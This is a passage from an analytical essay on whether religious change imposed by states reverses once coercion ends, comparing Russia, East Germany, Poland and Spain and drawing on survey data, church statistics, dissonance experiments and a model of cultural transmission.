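Russians' childhood memories seem to support the view that religion survived Soviet rule. In Pew's survey, 63% said they had been raised Orthodox, twice the share who called themselves Orthodox in 1991. Too few respondents grew up after the Soviet Union ended to explain the difference. Even if they made up a third of the sample and had all been raised Orthodox, 45% of the others must have been too. If these memories are right, many people who reported no religion in 1991 had received some kind of Orthodox upbringing. It can rarely have included regular churchgoing, since so few Soviet parents attended by 1970. But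 people who have become Orthodox may remember their childhood homes as more Orthodox than they were.

Pew asked Russians who had been raised without a religion and were now Orthodox why they had changed. Respondents could give more than one reason. 53% said that religion had become more acceptable in society, 45% that they wanted a connection with their national heritage, and 41% that they had unmet spiritual needs. Only 3% mentioned enjoying worship services. Greater acceptance fits the end of preference falsification, in which believers had hidden their faith, but it would also make it easier for people with no hidden faith to adopt a fashionable identity.

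When Pew asked Orthodox Russians what their religious identity was mainly about, 35% said personal faith, about as many said family tradition, and 17% said national culture. Still, across the Orthodox-majority countries, a median of 70% said that being Orthodox was important to truly sharing their country's national identity. In the Catholic-majority countries, where affiliation did not rise, the median was 57%.

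The idea that a true Russian is Orthodox is also much older than 1991. *Religious Culture* says that people of other faiths did not count as fully Russian before the revolution, and argues that communism never fully erased this distinction. So the national identity that spread in the 1990s was also, in part, one that communism had suppressed. The two accounts overlap, because a person could have believed in God privately for decades and started calling that belief Orthodoxy only when this national identity spread.

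Froese points out that many post-Soviet governments passed laws favouring the dominant religion and restricting its competitors. Religion in these countries recovered with official help, so its return does not show what would have happened if governments had only stopped punishing believers.

On present evidence, the survival of private faith explains the high level of belief better than national identity does, but national identity explains much of the rise in affiliation. A majority declared themselves believers in 1937, so some faith probably lasted in private. If the newly affiliated had long had a strong, suppressed wish to practise, churchgoing would probably have grown more. This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the same Russians about their private beliefs before and after the end of communist rule.

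Better evidence could come from private sources from the 1970s and 1980s, such as diaries, letters or anonymous interviews with emigrants. If people who later called themselves Orthodox were already praying and having children baptized in secret, their religion had survived. Family background would also help, because a resurfacing faith should have grown mostly among people with believing parents or grandparents, while a new national identity should have spread among ethnic Russians whatever their families believed.

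Minority faiths offer another test. Russian Baptists were also persecuted, but their faith is not tied to Russian national identity. If the end of persecution explains the religious revival, Baptists should have gained members in proportion to their earlier losses. The test would work only where the new laws left them as free to recruit as the Orthodox Church.

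## East Germany, Poland and Spain as tests of the contrast

Coercion ended in East Germany at the same time as in the rest of communist Europe, but religion hardly recovered there. Poland and Spain also complicate the comparison, because Polish Catholicism survived communism and then declined once the country was free, while Spain's dictatorship enforced religion instead of suppressing it.

### The German natural experiment

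Germany split into two states in 1949. West Germany guaranteed religious freedom and let the churches teach in state schools, while East Germany treated them as ideological enemies. Few people had chosen which state to live in, so Stolz and colleagues regard the division as a natural experiment, an event that exposes one of two similar groups to a treatment, in this case forty years of socialist rule, much as a researcher would in a trial.

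| East Germany | Early 1950s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People without a religion | 7.6% in 1950 | 69.3% in 1990 |
| Baptisms as a share of births | 85.8% in 1950 | 28.3% in 1970 |
| Confirmations among 14-year-olds | about 80% | 33.2% in 1958 |
| Jugendweihe among 14-year-olds | under 1% in 1953 | 74% in 1958, 99% in 1960 |

In West Germany, the share of people without a religion rose only from 3.7% to 11 or 12% over the same forty years.

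Until 1945 people left the churches at nearly the same rate in the areas that became East and West Germany, and until 1950 the churches in both baptized more than 80% of newborns. These church records, which begin in 1900, show that the East did not start secularizing decades before the West, as it would have had to if it were simply further along the same secular transition. Stolz and colleagues tested that explanation by fitting Voas's model to the European Social Survey of 2002. With both parts of the country at the same stage, the model correctly classified 91% of West Germans as religious, fuzzy or secular, but only 68% of East Germans, the worst result for any country. The fit for East Germans rose to 93% when the model treated them as a separate country near the end of the transition, but this assumes the early start that the church records rule out.

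The two declines also involved different people. *Losing My Religion as a Natural Experiment* (2021) reports that East Germans were ten times more likely than West Germans to leave their church in the 1950s and 1960s, and that in the East the less educated were more likely to leave, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is hard to explain if East Germany merely went through the western decline faster.

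Stolz and colleagues then analysed about 8,300 Protestants and people without a religion, whom the Protestant Church had surveyed in 1992, 2002 and 2012. West Germans scored 0.84 points higher than East Germans on a five-point scale of church attendance. After controlling for whether people had a religion, the gap shrank to 0.07 points, and the result for belief in God was similar. Stolz and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of the difference comes from people who had left the church or had never belonged to one. But people outside a church seldom attend services anywhere, so belonging and attendance partly measure the same thing, which makes this finding less informative. The timing of the decline is better evidence that the state caused it, especially the collapse in confirmations in 1958, when the government cracked down.

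The same surveys show that East Germany did not have many private believers. In the East, 55% of people believed in neither God nor a higher power, compared with 16% in the West. Russians had mostly stopped attending church but kept some belief, whereas East Germans lost both.

### How similar the two Germanies were before 1949

A natural experiment depends on its groups being similar, and Stolz and colleagues give three reasons for caution in comparing East and West Germany. East Germany was mostly Protestant, and Protestants tend to practise less than Catholics, which is why the later surveys the researchers used leave out Catholics. The East was also slightly less religious before the division. Finally, 3.4 million people, many of whom may have been religious, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961.

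They calculated that even if everyone who left had belonged to a church, this emigration would have raised the share of people without a religion by only 1.7 points. The share actually rose by 17.6 points, so emigration cannot explain most of the rise in those years. The calculation does not rule out a larger effect on later generations, because the people who left may have included the most committed parents, who would have been the most likely to defy the state and raise religious children.

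Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, give more weight to differences that predate the division. The border followed the boundaries of older states and provinces, and the populations on either side already differed. In 1925 the future East was 91% Protestant and the future West 49%. Left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the East in December 1924 and 25.4% in the West. Between 1900 and 1910, western churches recorded about 55 participations in Holy Communion for every 100 Protestants, and eastern churches about 39. The communion gap appears even between counties that touched the later border.

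These differences mean that communism may not explain the whole present gap between East and West. A gap that already existed in 1910 cannot explain why confirmations fell by more than half in the 1950s, but it could explain why coercion worked so well. Becker and colleagues quote the historian Lucian Hölscher, who suggests that a long-standing distance from the Church made people in parts of the East more receptive to socialist convictions. If so, the church was already weak when the East German state acted against it.

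### The Jugendweihe and what parents did

East Germany's ruling party revived the Jugendweihe, a nineteenth-century ceremony, in 1954. Like confirmation, it was held around Easter for 14-year-olds. Candidates attended a year of classes, pledged allegiance to the state before their families and received a book. Afterwards adults addressed them with the formal *Sie*, and many had their first alcoholic drink. Plough's *Why We're Still Atheists* (2024), an essay by a writer born in East Germany in 1985, describes both pressure and real enthusiasm for the presents and the family party.

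The penalties for refusing fell on the children. A devout father might accept a worse job for his faith but hesitate to impose one on his daughter. Stolz and colleagues argue that even religious parents gave up religion because doing so was in their children's interest. Parents who gave way also stopped raising their children in the faith, so the penalties directly disrupted the passing of religion from one generation to the next.

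At first, both the Protestant and Catholic churches refused confirmation to children who had taken part in the Jugendweihe, so families had to choose between the two. Most chose the Jugendweihe, and the Protestant churches later allowed both. Estimates of participation by 1960 differ, with one nearer 88% than 99%, but in all the sources the rise took only a few years. Refusing must have become harder as more classmates took part, as in the tipping-point model.

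Some families held out. In interviews by the sociologist Monika Wohlrab-Sahr and her colleagues, a Catholic couple recalled a school official warning them that their son would have trouble getting an apprenticeship if he did not take part. They replied that this was their worry and that Catholics could serve only one master. They later admitted that their son did have problems.

Among East Germans surveyed in 1992 who were Protestant or had no religion, 31.6% of those born between 1941 and 1950 had never had a religion, compared with 77.4% of those born in the 1960s. By 1978 the state had less need to put pressure on the churches. It agreed that year to interfere less with them, but it kept its monopoly on education. More than 90% of East German women had jobs by the late 1980s, so children also spent much of the day in state childcare.

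### After the coercion ended

Baptisms in East Germany rose slightly and briefly after 1989, but not enough to make up for earlier losses. More people left the churches right after reunification than in any year of communist rule, mainly to avoid the church tax. Churches had helped organize the protests that brought down the government, and crowds had filled them in 1989, but few of the protesters stayed. By 2022, fewer than 15% of people in the former East were Protestant and about 5% were Catholic.

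The Jugendweihe outlasted the state that had promoted it. Participation dipped when the penalties ended, but by 1999 more than 60% of young East Germans were taking part voluntarily. The Plough essayist had hers years after the Berlin Wall fell and looked forward to it. She recalls that friends who chose confirmation seemed to have nothing she lacked.

The continued decline in the 1990s may partly have been a reaction to reunification. Many easterners felt that West Germans had taken over their country, and the churches could look like western institutions. Being secular, like buying eastern brands, could then be a way of staying East German. This would be reactance against religion, with the pressure coming from the West. But it cannot explain why so few people had a religion to return to by 1990.

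### A forced change that people made their own

In *“Forced” Secularity?*, Wohlrab-Sahr (2011) argues that coercion explains how East Germans became secular but not why they stayed secular. Between 2003 and 2006, her team interviewed 24 families, usually three generations together, and 24 individuals. Most of the grandparents had grown up in a church and had to decide whether to leave it. For the parents, someone else had often made that decision. The grandchildren were teenagers or younger when the state collapsed, and had grown up in a society where people hardly talked about religion.

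Many interviewees believed they had good reasons for a change that had begun under pressure. The ruling party had taught that science and religion were irreconcilable, but the idea was much older than East Germany, and people could accept it without accepting the party. One mother said that as she learned science she became an atheist, though never a Communist. Others thought it fair for a state to demand loyalty, or treated leaving the church as a formality that came with a new job, and one compared the Jugendweihe to a vaccination.

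Wohlrab-Sahr calls this "forced secularity", meaning both the pressure and the way people came to accept its result as their own. She writes that without repression, the change would have been slower and less thorough. But once people saw secularity as rational, it could survive the state's collapse.

Interviews held up to fifty years later cannot show why people left the church in 1958. Someone who left out of fear may prefer to remember being convinced by science. Wohlrab-Sahr acknowledges this, but replies that people come to accept what was done to them through such later reasons. She is right that these reasons affect whether people return to the church, even if they are inaccurate. Someone who now believes he left for good reasons will not go back just because the original threat has gone.

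Her argument makes forced and willing change harder to tell apart, because the same change can be forced at the start and willing later. The grandchildren were never forced, since they had no faith to give up and nobody threatened them.

Defenders of the claim about willing adoption can reply that East Germany's secularity lasted because East Germans had come to hold it willingly. But if a forced change counts as willing because it lasted, no evidence could contradict the claim. A fair test would measure willingness before the coercion ends and then check whether it predicts what persists. No survey did this in East Germany. Even if one had, the result would support only the claim that changes last when people come to endorse them, not the claim that changes last longer when they are free from the start.

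### Why the same methods failed in Poland

Poland's communist government also wanted a secular population, yet about half of Polish Catholics attended Mass on a typical Sunday in the 1980s. Stolz and colleagues suggest four reasons why East Germany's state was more successful at secularizing its population. It faced a Protestant population with weaker ties to the Church. It applied pressure gradually and consistently, which avoided creating martyrs, whereas Poland's less systematic methods provoked resistance. Nazism had discredited German nationalism, so East German churches could not present themselves as defenders of the nation. The Nazis had also put the churches under pressure, so communist rule was the second long period of pressure the churches faced.

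These explanations are tentative, as Stolz and colleagues say, and comparing two countries cannot show which explanation matters most. The third fits Poland particularly well. The Polish Church had kept national identity alive when foreign powers ruled the country. Under communism it sheltered the opposition, so going to Mass could be political as well as religious.

The Church's own figures give some support to this. ISKK's *Annuarium Statisticum Ecclesiae in Polonia 2024* (2025), the yearbook of the Polish Church's statistical institute, lists attendance for every year since 1980 except 2020. Parishes count the people at Mass on one Sunday, and the institute expresses the total as a share of the Catholics who are obliged to attend. The highest figure, 57.0%, is for 1982, when the country was under martial law, but attendance fell back to 51.2% the next year.

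### Poland's decline since 1989

| Year | Catholics at Sunday Mass | Catholics taking communion | Share of those at Mass who took communion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 51.0% | 7.8% | 15% |
| 1990 | 50.3% | 10.7% | 21% |
| 2000 | 47.5% | 19.4% | 41% |
| 2010 | 41.0% | 16.4% | 40% |
| 2019 | 36.9% | 16.7% | 45% |
| 2021 | 28.3% | 12.9% | 46% |
| 2024 | 29.6% | 14.6% | 50% |

Attendance fell slowly at first, from an average of 51.6% in the 1980s to 46.8% in the 1990s. If some people had gone to Mass mainly to oppose the government, their departure therefore lowered attendance by about five points at most. The decline sped up after 2005, and attendance dropped by almost nine points between 2019 and 2021.

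The communion figures suggest that the least committed Polish churchgoers left, since most of those who stopped attending were evidently not regular communicants. The share of Catholics taking communion on the counted Sunday was nearly twice as high in 2024 as in 1980, although far fewer attended. Catholics everywhere now take communion more often, so the increase does not prove that the devout core grew.

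Surveys show the same decline, but with higher attendance. The polling institute CBOS has asked Poles the same questions every month for almost thirty years. Its *Religijność Polaków w ostatnich dziesięcioleciach* (2024) reports that about half of adults attended once a week until 2009, and about 45% in the following decade. In early 2024, 34% attended once a week and another 5% more often. That total is about ten points above the Church's count, so Poles, like Quebecers before them, seem to overstate their attendance. The share who never attend rose from about 12% in the mid-2010s to 22%. CBOS began offering telephone and online interviews in May 2020, which may explain part of this rise, but the Church's count fell just as sharply.

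Weekly attendance has fallen fastest among the young. In 1992 about 69% of Poles aged 18 to 24 attended weekly, almost the same share as among all adults. By 2021 about 23% did, compared with 43% of all adults. TVP Info's *Polska sekularyzuje się najszybciej na świecie*, a news report on the international study of age gaps by Stolz and his colleagues, says Poland had the widest generation gap of any country. This gap cannot be a delayed effect of atheist schooling, since the least religious Poles never experienced it. They also had far more religious instruction at school than their parents. Notes from Poland's *Church attendance in Poland stable at 30%* (2025) explains that classes in Catholicism returned to public schools in 1990 and that the Church chooses the teachers and curricula.

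Teenagers are now leaving those classes too. Attendance across all types of school fell from 88% in 2018–19 to 75.6% in 2024–25. In primary schools it was still 86%, but in academic secondary schools, where pupils are old enough to have a say, it fell from 57.5% to 48.1% in one year. Church weddings fell from 70% of weddings in 2014 to 50% in 2024, and the number of men training to be diocesan priests halved between 2018 and 2024.

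Affiliation has changed much less than practice. In April 2024, 88.8% of adults told CBOS that they belonged to the Roman Catholic Church, although 15% of those aged 18 to 24 had no religion. The Church baptized about 247,000 people in 2024, close to the number of births. Poland therefore resembles Quebec in the 1970s and 1980s, when practice was well into its decline but affiliation was still high.

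Mass attendance also varies widely within Poland. In the southern diocese of Tarnów, 62.3% of Catholics attended Mass in 2024, compared with 17.5% in Koszalin-Kołobrzeg on the Baltic coast. Several of the dioceses with the lowest rates are in the lands that Poland gained from Germany in 1945, where almost everyone was a newcomer and parishes had to start again. But rates are almost as low in Łódź and Sosnowiec, old industrial cities with no such history.

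### Explanations for the Polish decline

When CBOS asked people why they had stopped practising, the most common answers were that they felt no need, were indifferent or had lost interest. Criticism of the Church came second, including objections to its involvement in politics, its hypocrisy and its outdated message. Few gave the pandemic or sexual abuse by priests as the main reason. CBOS (2022) found that nearly 85% of those who did not practise had once practised, so most could in principle return.

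Polish commentators tend to put more blame on the Church. Guzik (2025), in *Poll*, reports that trust in it fell from 58% in September 2016 to 35.1% in September 2025, and that commentators attribute this to the bishops' interest in politics and money and their handling of abuse. In October 2020 the country's constitutional court banned most of the few abortions that were still legal. The Church had long supported a stricter law, and some of the huge protests that followed took place inside or outside churches. But people who drift away from a church may also come to trust it less, so falling trust could be a result of the decline as well as a cause. The two sets of answers are also compatible, since someone who has lost interest in Mass can also be annoyed with the bishops.

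The pandemic offers a rare test of hysteresis in a free society because the limits on the number of people at Mass were external and temporary. If attendance had kept falling at its average rate for 2010 to 2019, it would have been about 34.6% in 2024, but it was five points lower. This suggests that some people who stopped going because of the restrictions did not return when they could. The abortion protests fall in the same years, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap. Still, the restrictions seem to have had a lasting effect, even though nobody intended them as a campaign against religion.

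### Spain under Franco and after

General Francisco Franco won the Spanish Civil War in 1939, after people on the opposing side had killed nearly 7,000 priests, monks and nuns. His government made Catholicism the state religion. It repealed the divorce law, made religious instruction compulsory in schools, paid the clergy and gave the Church a role in censorship. Baptized Catholics could marry in a civil ceremony only if they formally left the faith. Protestants could worship in private but not hold public ceremonies. No law required adults to attend Mass, but in the 1940s a job could depend on a certificate of good conduct from the parish priest. A treaty with the Vatican in 1953 confirmed the Church's privileges.

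Spain's enforcement of Catholicism weakened before the dictatorship ended. After the Second Vatican Council endorsed religious freedom, Spain passed a law in 1967 that let people of other faiths worship in public, with restrictions. By the early 1970s, many bishops wanted to distance the Church from the government. Franco died in November 1975. The constitution of 1978 ended the state religion, and divorce became legal again in 1981.

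Practice had started to fall by then, but the size of the fall is uncertain because surveys from the 1960s and early 1970s used different categories. Their estimates of practising Catholics range from about two thirds of adults to more than four fifths. In 1981 about 40% attended weekly. Even from the lower estimate, that is a fall of some 25 points in little more than a decade. The deaths of older generations could account for at most about 18 of those points, so some adults must have stopped going. The decline is easier to date from the Church's recruitment. The number of men training for the priesthood fell by more than half between the early 1960s and the early 1970s, while Franco was still in power and religion was still compulsory at school.

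Affiliation in Spain fell much later. Nearly everyone was nominally Catholic in the 1960s, and about 90% still called themselves Catholic in 1978. The share fell to a little over 80% around 2000 and is about 55% in recent surveys by the state polling institute, the Centro de Investigaciones Sociológicas. Only about a fifth of the total fall had happened by 1978. About 40% of Spaniards now have no religion, and about 20% call themselves practising Catholics.

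One explanation for the decline in Spain is that people gave up a religion they had practised under pressure. Parts of the country had low attendance and strong anticlerical movements before the war, so Franco's rules probably led people to attend church against their wishes. Such preference falsification would explain some of the fall in practice in the 1960s and 1970s. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in affiliation since 2000, which is greatest among people born after Franco's death, whom nobody forced to be Catholic.

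The other main explanation is social change. Spain's economy grew very quickly in the 1960s, and millions of people moved from villages to cities. The sociologist Alfonso Pérez-Agote describes three waves of secularization in Spain. The first came before the Civil War and was marked by hostility to the Church. The second began in the 1960s, when people lost interest in the Church. The third began in the 1990s among young people who had grown up knowing little about religion. Church attendance also fell sharply in Quebec and the Netherlands in the 1960s and 1970s, though neither had been through a dictatorship like Spain's. Spain would probably have secularized without Franco, and his rule may have delayed the decline, deepened it or both.

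### Where the three cases belong

Spain and Poland each include two different changes, which belong in different places in the fourfold table.

| Change | Mainly chosen or forced | Outcome | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany's decline from the 1950s | Forced | Lasted | Counts against it |
| Communist pressure on Polish religion | Forced | Little decline to reverse | None |
| Poland's decline since 1989 | Chosen | Has lasted so far | Fits, but weakly |
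| Franco's enforcement of Catholicism | Forced, towards religion | Reversed | Fits, if the claim covers any imposed change |
| Spain's decline since the 1960s | Chosen | Has lasted | Fits, but weakly |

East Germany is the strongest evidence against the claim that coerced secularization reverses once the coercion ends. It shows that forced changes do not always reverse, though one case cannot show that they usually last. Earlier differences between East and West Germany weaken this evidence only slightly, because most of the decline in religion still happened under pressure.

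In Poland, communist pressure caused too little religious decline to test the claim. The later decline was voluntary, like Quebec's, and its likely causes are also still present. Its steepest part is only a few years old.

The Catholicism that Franco enforced in Spain did not last, which seems to support the claim, but a comparison with East Germany suggests a different reason for its decline. Both dictatorships lasted about forty years, controlled the schools and made jobs or education depend on conformity, yet East German secularity survived while Spanish Catholicism shrank. Force cannot explain this difference, since both governments used it. The direction of the change might, because East Germany's government pushed people the way much of Western Europe was already going, while Franco pushed them the other way.

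The whole comparison between voluntary secularization and coerced atheism is limited because the chosen changes in Quebec and Western Europe all followed the long-term trend away from religion. They may have lasted for that reason and not because people chose them. Cases where people freely became more religious, against the trend, would help to separate the effect of choice from that of the trend. If such revivals faded as quickly as Franco's Catholicism did, choice would have done little to make them last. The rise in adult baptisms in France is one candidate, but it is too recent to judge.

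## Whether willing adoption itself makes change harder to undo

If the declines in Quebec and Western Europe lasted because they followed the long-term trend, it may not have mattered that people chose them. But there is a psychological argument that choice itself makes a change last. People who feel forced try to get back what they have lost. People who only comply outwardly keep their old beliefs, so they can return to their old conduct once the force ends. People who think they acted freely adjust their beliefs to fit what they did, so they have no reason to return.

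### The psychological case

The American psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea of reactance in 1966. In one of his experiments, students rated several records and expected to choose one to keep. When the researchers told some of them that their third choice was no longer available, those students tended to like it more than before. Brehm thought reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat, but arises only if people already believed they had the freedom.

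Reactance can preserve a religion only while people feel they have lost a freedom they expected to have. A Russian woman who had gone to church before 1917 knew what the state had taken from her, but her grandson, who had never expected to go, had no such freedom to defend. People who only comply outwardly can also keep a religion alive, but their hidden beliefs die with them unless they teach their children.

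The argument that free choice changes beliefs comes from a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. They had male students at Stanford spend an hour on dull tasks, such as filling a tray with spools and turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. They then paid some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group did the tasks but told no lie. Afterwards an interviewer asked everyone to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The results, for 20 students in each group, were as follows.

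| Group | Average rating of the tasks |
|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Students paid $20, worth over $200 today, could tell themselves that they had lied for the money. A dollar was too little to justify the lie, so students paid $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting. By the same reasoning, a severe penalty gives people an excuse for abandoning their religion, whereas people who stop going to church without being threatened have to find other reasons for it.

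Later researchers mostly varied how free participants felt instead of how much they earned. In the typical experiment, researchers asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and either reminded them that they could refuse or just told them to write it. Many of these studies were tiny. One from 1983 had ten people in each group and found an implausibly large difference of 2.4 standard deviations.

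The largest test so far found no effect of choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of those asked to argue against their own opinion were asked to argue for higher tuition fees. On a nine-point scale, support for the policy rose by 1.00 point among students who had been free to refuse and by 0.97 among those who had been instructed to argue for it. The students did notice the difference, since the first group rated their freedom at 6.5 out of nine and the second at 4.4. The results rule out, with 95% confidence, an effect of choice on attitude change larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

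Writing the essay did have an effect, since support rose only about half as much, by 0.47 points, among students who wrote about a neutral topic. Vaidis and colleagues think this could be due to the inconsistency between the students' opinions and their essays, as Festinger argued, or the students could have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Either way, students' opinions moved towards what they had argued for, whether or not they felt free to refuse.

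This result is a problem for the claim that willing adoption itself makes change harder to undo. Soviet pupils whose homework was to convert a family member had to think up arguments for atheism. If the result applies to them, the exercise would have influenced them about as much as if they had volunteered. It would also help explain why some East Germans came to believe in a change they had made under pressure.

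However, the essays took five minutes, the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, and an instruction from an experimenter is much milder than the threat of losing a job. The experiment also did not repeat Festinger and Carlsmith's comparison of payments. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, discusses research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies, where commitments last much longer. For now, the laboratory evidence gives little reason to think that freedom itself makes a change of belief larger, and it does not show whether freedom makes the change last longer.

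### When a ban on German backfired

There is better evidence that force can provoke resistance across a whole community. Before the First World War, Germans were the largest immigrant group in the United States, and many of their children went to church schools that taught partly in German. After the country entered the war, many states restricted foreign languages in schools. In 1919 Indiana and Ohio specifically banned German from elementary schools, including private ones. The Supreme Court struck down such restrictions on private schools in 1923.

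Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, examined how the ban affected the sons of German immigrants later in life. She compared men from Indiana and Ohio who were young enough to have been at school under the ban with older men from the same states, then made the same comparison in neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. If the war had made all young German Americans feel more German, the age groups would have differed in all four states, whereas an effect of the ban should appear only in Indiana and Ohio. For two of her outcomes, she used census records to follow about 14,600 men who had lived near the state borders in 1920.

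| Outcome among men with two German parents | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| Names they gave their children | More German, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert |
| Marrying someone of German descent | 7 to 9 percentage points more likely |
| Volunteering for the US Army in the Second World War | About 7 percentage points less likely |

The effect on volunteering is large, since only about 13% of the younger men volunteered. Fouka found no such effect among Italian Americans, who had no comparable network of schools. The ban also did not reduce the affected men's years of education, so worse schooling does not seem to explain the results.

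The marriage result is the weakest of the three. Before adjustment for how many potential German partners lived nearby, the ban appeared to make marriage outside the group more common. The result also failed a stricter statistical test that the other two passed. Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration* reports an effect on marriage of only about one point, on a base of 40%, and an effect on volunteering of about ten points, which may come from a different draft. Fouka's published article, *Backlash* (2020), reports effects in the same direction for all three outcomes.

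In another study, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer looked at immigrant children from all non-English-speaking backgrounds. Warren summarizes their result as very little change in fluency, schooling or military service from English-only laws. Immigrant children were already becoming American quickly without the laws. The two findings are compatible, because a law could leave most immigrants' English unchanged and still anger a well-organized minority.

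Fouka's study shows that force can strengthen the identity it is meant to weaken. It does not show that willing changes last longer, because it compares an imposed change with no change. The ban also had one lasting effect that its supporters wanted. After the Supreme Court's decision ended the ban, most church schools did not bring back lessons in German, and the number of high school students learning it never returned to its pre-war level. The men affected by the ban felt more German even though the lessons had stopped, much as attendance did in Russia.

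Other governments have used schools to change people's identity, sometimes successfully. Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, lists nineteenth-century France as a success, and the secularization of schools in Turkey and the Germanization of schools in Prussia as cases of backlash. She concludes that such policies work better when people can realistically meet the demands, gain a lot by doing so, and face strict enforcement. East Germany met all three conditions: taking part in the Jugendweihe was easy, it preserved access to university, and refusing had serious consequences. Rohner and Zhuravskaya (2024) also find both successes and failures in *The Economics of Nation-Building*, their review of research on how states build national identity.

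### Why outnumbered parents may teach harder

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier developed a model of cultural transmission that can explain Fouka's results. In their model, parents want their children to share their culture and can put effort into teaching it. Children whose parents do not succeed directly copy a random adult. If *d* is the chance that religious parents succeed directly and *q* is the religious share of the population, the chance that their child becomes religious is

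*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

When nearly everyone is religious, parents can leave the job to neighbours and teachers. When few people are, a child who copies a random adult will probably become secular, so parents have more reason to teach. Suppose that *V* is how much parents value having a religious child, and that teaching costs them *d*²/2, so that each extra bit of success is harder to achieve. Parents then do best by choosing

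*d* = (1 − *q*)*V*

With *V* at 0.8, religious parents in a population that is 90% religious pass on their religion directly 8% of the time, and 91% of their children become religious. In a population that is 16% religious, they do so 67% of the time, but only 72% of their children become religious. Despite the parents' greater effort, the share of their children who do not become religious is about three times as high.

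The extra effort can still bring a religion back. Suppose secular parents care less about passing on their outlook, with a *V* of 0.2, and rarely feel outnumbered. The religious share then rises from 16% to 25%, 35% and 45% over the next three generations, and eventually settles at 80%. In this model, unlike the tipping-point model, a temporary shock cannot permanently lower the religious share as long as some believers remain and parents' values stay the same.

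Fouka's findings partly fit the model. The ban made children's names more German in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population, as expected if outnumbered parents tried harder. The effect was also stronger where there were more Lutherans, whose churches cared most about preserving German. Sons of a German father and a non-German mother did not give their children more German names, perhaps because their parents cared less about passing on the culture. But those sons also volunteered less for the army, which is harder to explain by what their parents taught them.

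The affected men ended up more German than the others, and more teaching at home may not fully explain this, since it might only have made up for the lost lessons. Fouka suggests that friends who reacted the same way reinforced one another. It also helped that the ban restricted only schools, because parents could still respond through churches, clubs and Sunday schools.

Parents' efforts can fail because they lack the means to teach, like Muslims in Soviet Central Asia who could no longer get religious books their children could read. Penalties can also lower *V*. If being religious keeps a child out of university, even devout parents may prefer that their child not be religious. When *V* falls to zero, they stop trying, and the religious share shrinks with every generation. The penalties in East Germany worked this way, whereas the American ban did not threaten the prospects of children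 who learned German at home.

Surroundings can also lower *V* without any penalty. Voas and Storm found that religious people in more secular regions of Europe were less likely to want faith taught at home, which is nearly the opposite of what the model predicts. Close communities such as the German Lutherans may react to being outnumbered, while people less attached to their religion adapt to those around them.

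The model also does not distinguish between forced and willing change. Catholic parents are equally outnumbered whether their neighbours stopped going to Mass freely or out of fear. Force could matter if it made parents angry enough to raise *V*, but it can also frighten them into giving up.

### What separates Quebec from Russia

Quebec and Russia differ less than the usual contrast suggests. Religious practice stayed low in both, rising only slightly in Russia after 1991. They differ in affiliation, which more than doubled in Russia but held steady in Quebec for forty years and then fell. Five explanations for this difference do not depend on whether the original change was willing.

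| Possible explanation | Quebec | Russia | East Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the teaching of children broken? | At home, largely; schools taught religion until 2008 | Largely, though many recall an Orthodox upbringing | Largely |
| How long did the disruption last? | About 60 years so far | About 70 years | About 40 years |
| Did institutions and believers survive? | Both did | Few churches, many believers | Churches did, but few believers |
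| Was there a satisfying substitute? | Yes, the provincial state and its nationalism | Yes, until the Soviet state collapsed | Yes, and the Jugendweihe outlasted the state |
| Did the old religion still serve a need? | Less and less as a mark of nationality | Yes, as a mark of nationality | Hardly |

The length of the disruption cannot explain the difference, because Russia's lasted longest and yet Russia had the largest recovery in affiliation. The survival of institutions cannot explain it either, because Russia had closed most of its churches while Quebec's stayed open.

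The break in religious teaching explains why practice stayed low in both Russia and East Germany. Because it happened in both places, it cannot by itself explain why affiliation rose only in Russia, but it may account for part of the difference. Many Russians remembered some kind of Orthodox upbringing, which gave them something to identify with, whereas most younger East Germans had never had a religion.

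Quebec and Russia differ most clearly in whether people still have a substitute for the old religion and whether they need that religion, in both cases as a source of national identity. Quebecers still have the provincial government and secular institutions that took over this role from the Church, whereas Russians lost their Soviet identity in 1991 and could turn to Orthodoxy. Calling oneself Orthodox can meet this need without weekly churchgoing, which explains why affiliation recovered in Russia but practice did not.

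The same explanation works fairly well for Poland, where in 1989 the Church lost its role in opposing the government, and for the Czech Republic, where many people had long associated the Church with foreign rule.

However, it is easy to find an unmet need in any country where religion recovered, and a substitute in any country where it did not. A proper test would measure how strongly people connected their nation with a church before the political change, then check whether this predicted recovery.

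Willingness could still have had its own effect. But Quebec and Russia also differ in their national identities, their governments and whether people had been pressured toward religion or away from it, so comparing them cannot show how large that effect was.

### The same process in opposite directions

If social pressure helped fill Quebec's churches, just as persecution emptied Russia's, both histories may be examples of the same process, in which people move towards what they would do freely once the pressure ends.

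Suppose that in two countries 25% of adults would go to church every week if nobody pressured them either way. Social pressure keeps attendance at 60% in the first country, and persecution keeps it at 5% in the second. When the pressure and persecution end, attendance falls to 25% in the first country and rises to 25% in the second. People in both countries have started doing what they wanted, but an observer who looked only at religious decline would see a lasting decline in the first and a reversed one in the second.

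This argument can explain much of the early fall in church attendance in Quebec and some of Spain's, because reluctant churchgoers could stop at once. It can also explain why affiliation rose so much more than attendance in Russia, if many people wanted to call themselves Orthodox but few had ever wanted to attend every week.

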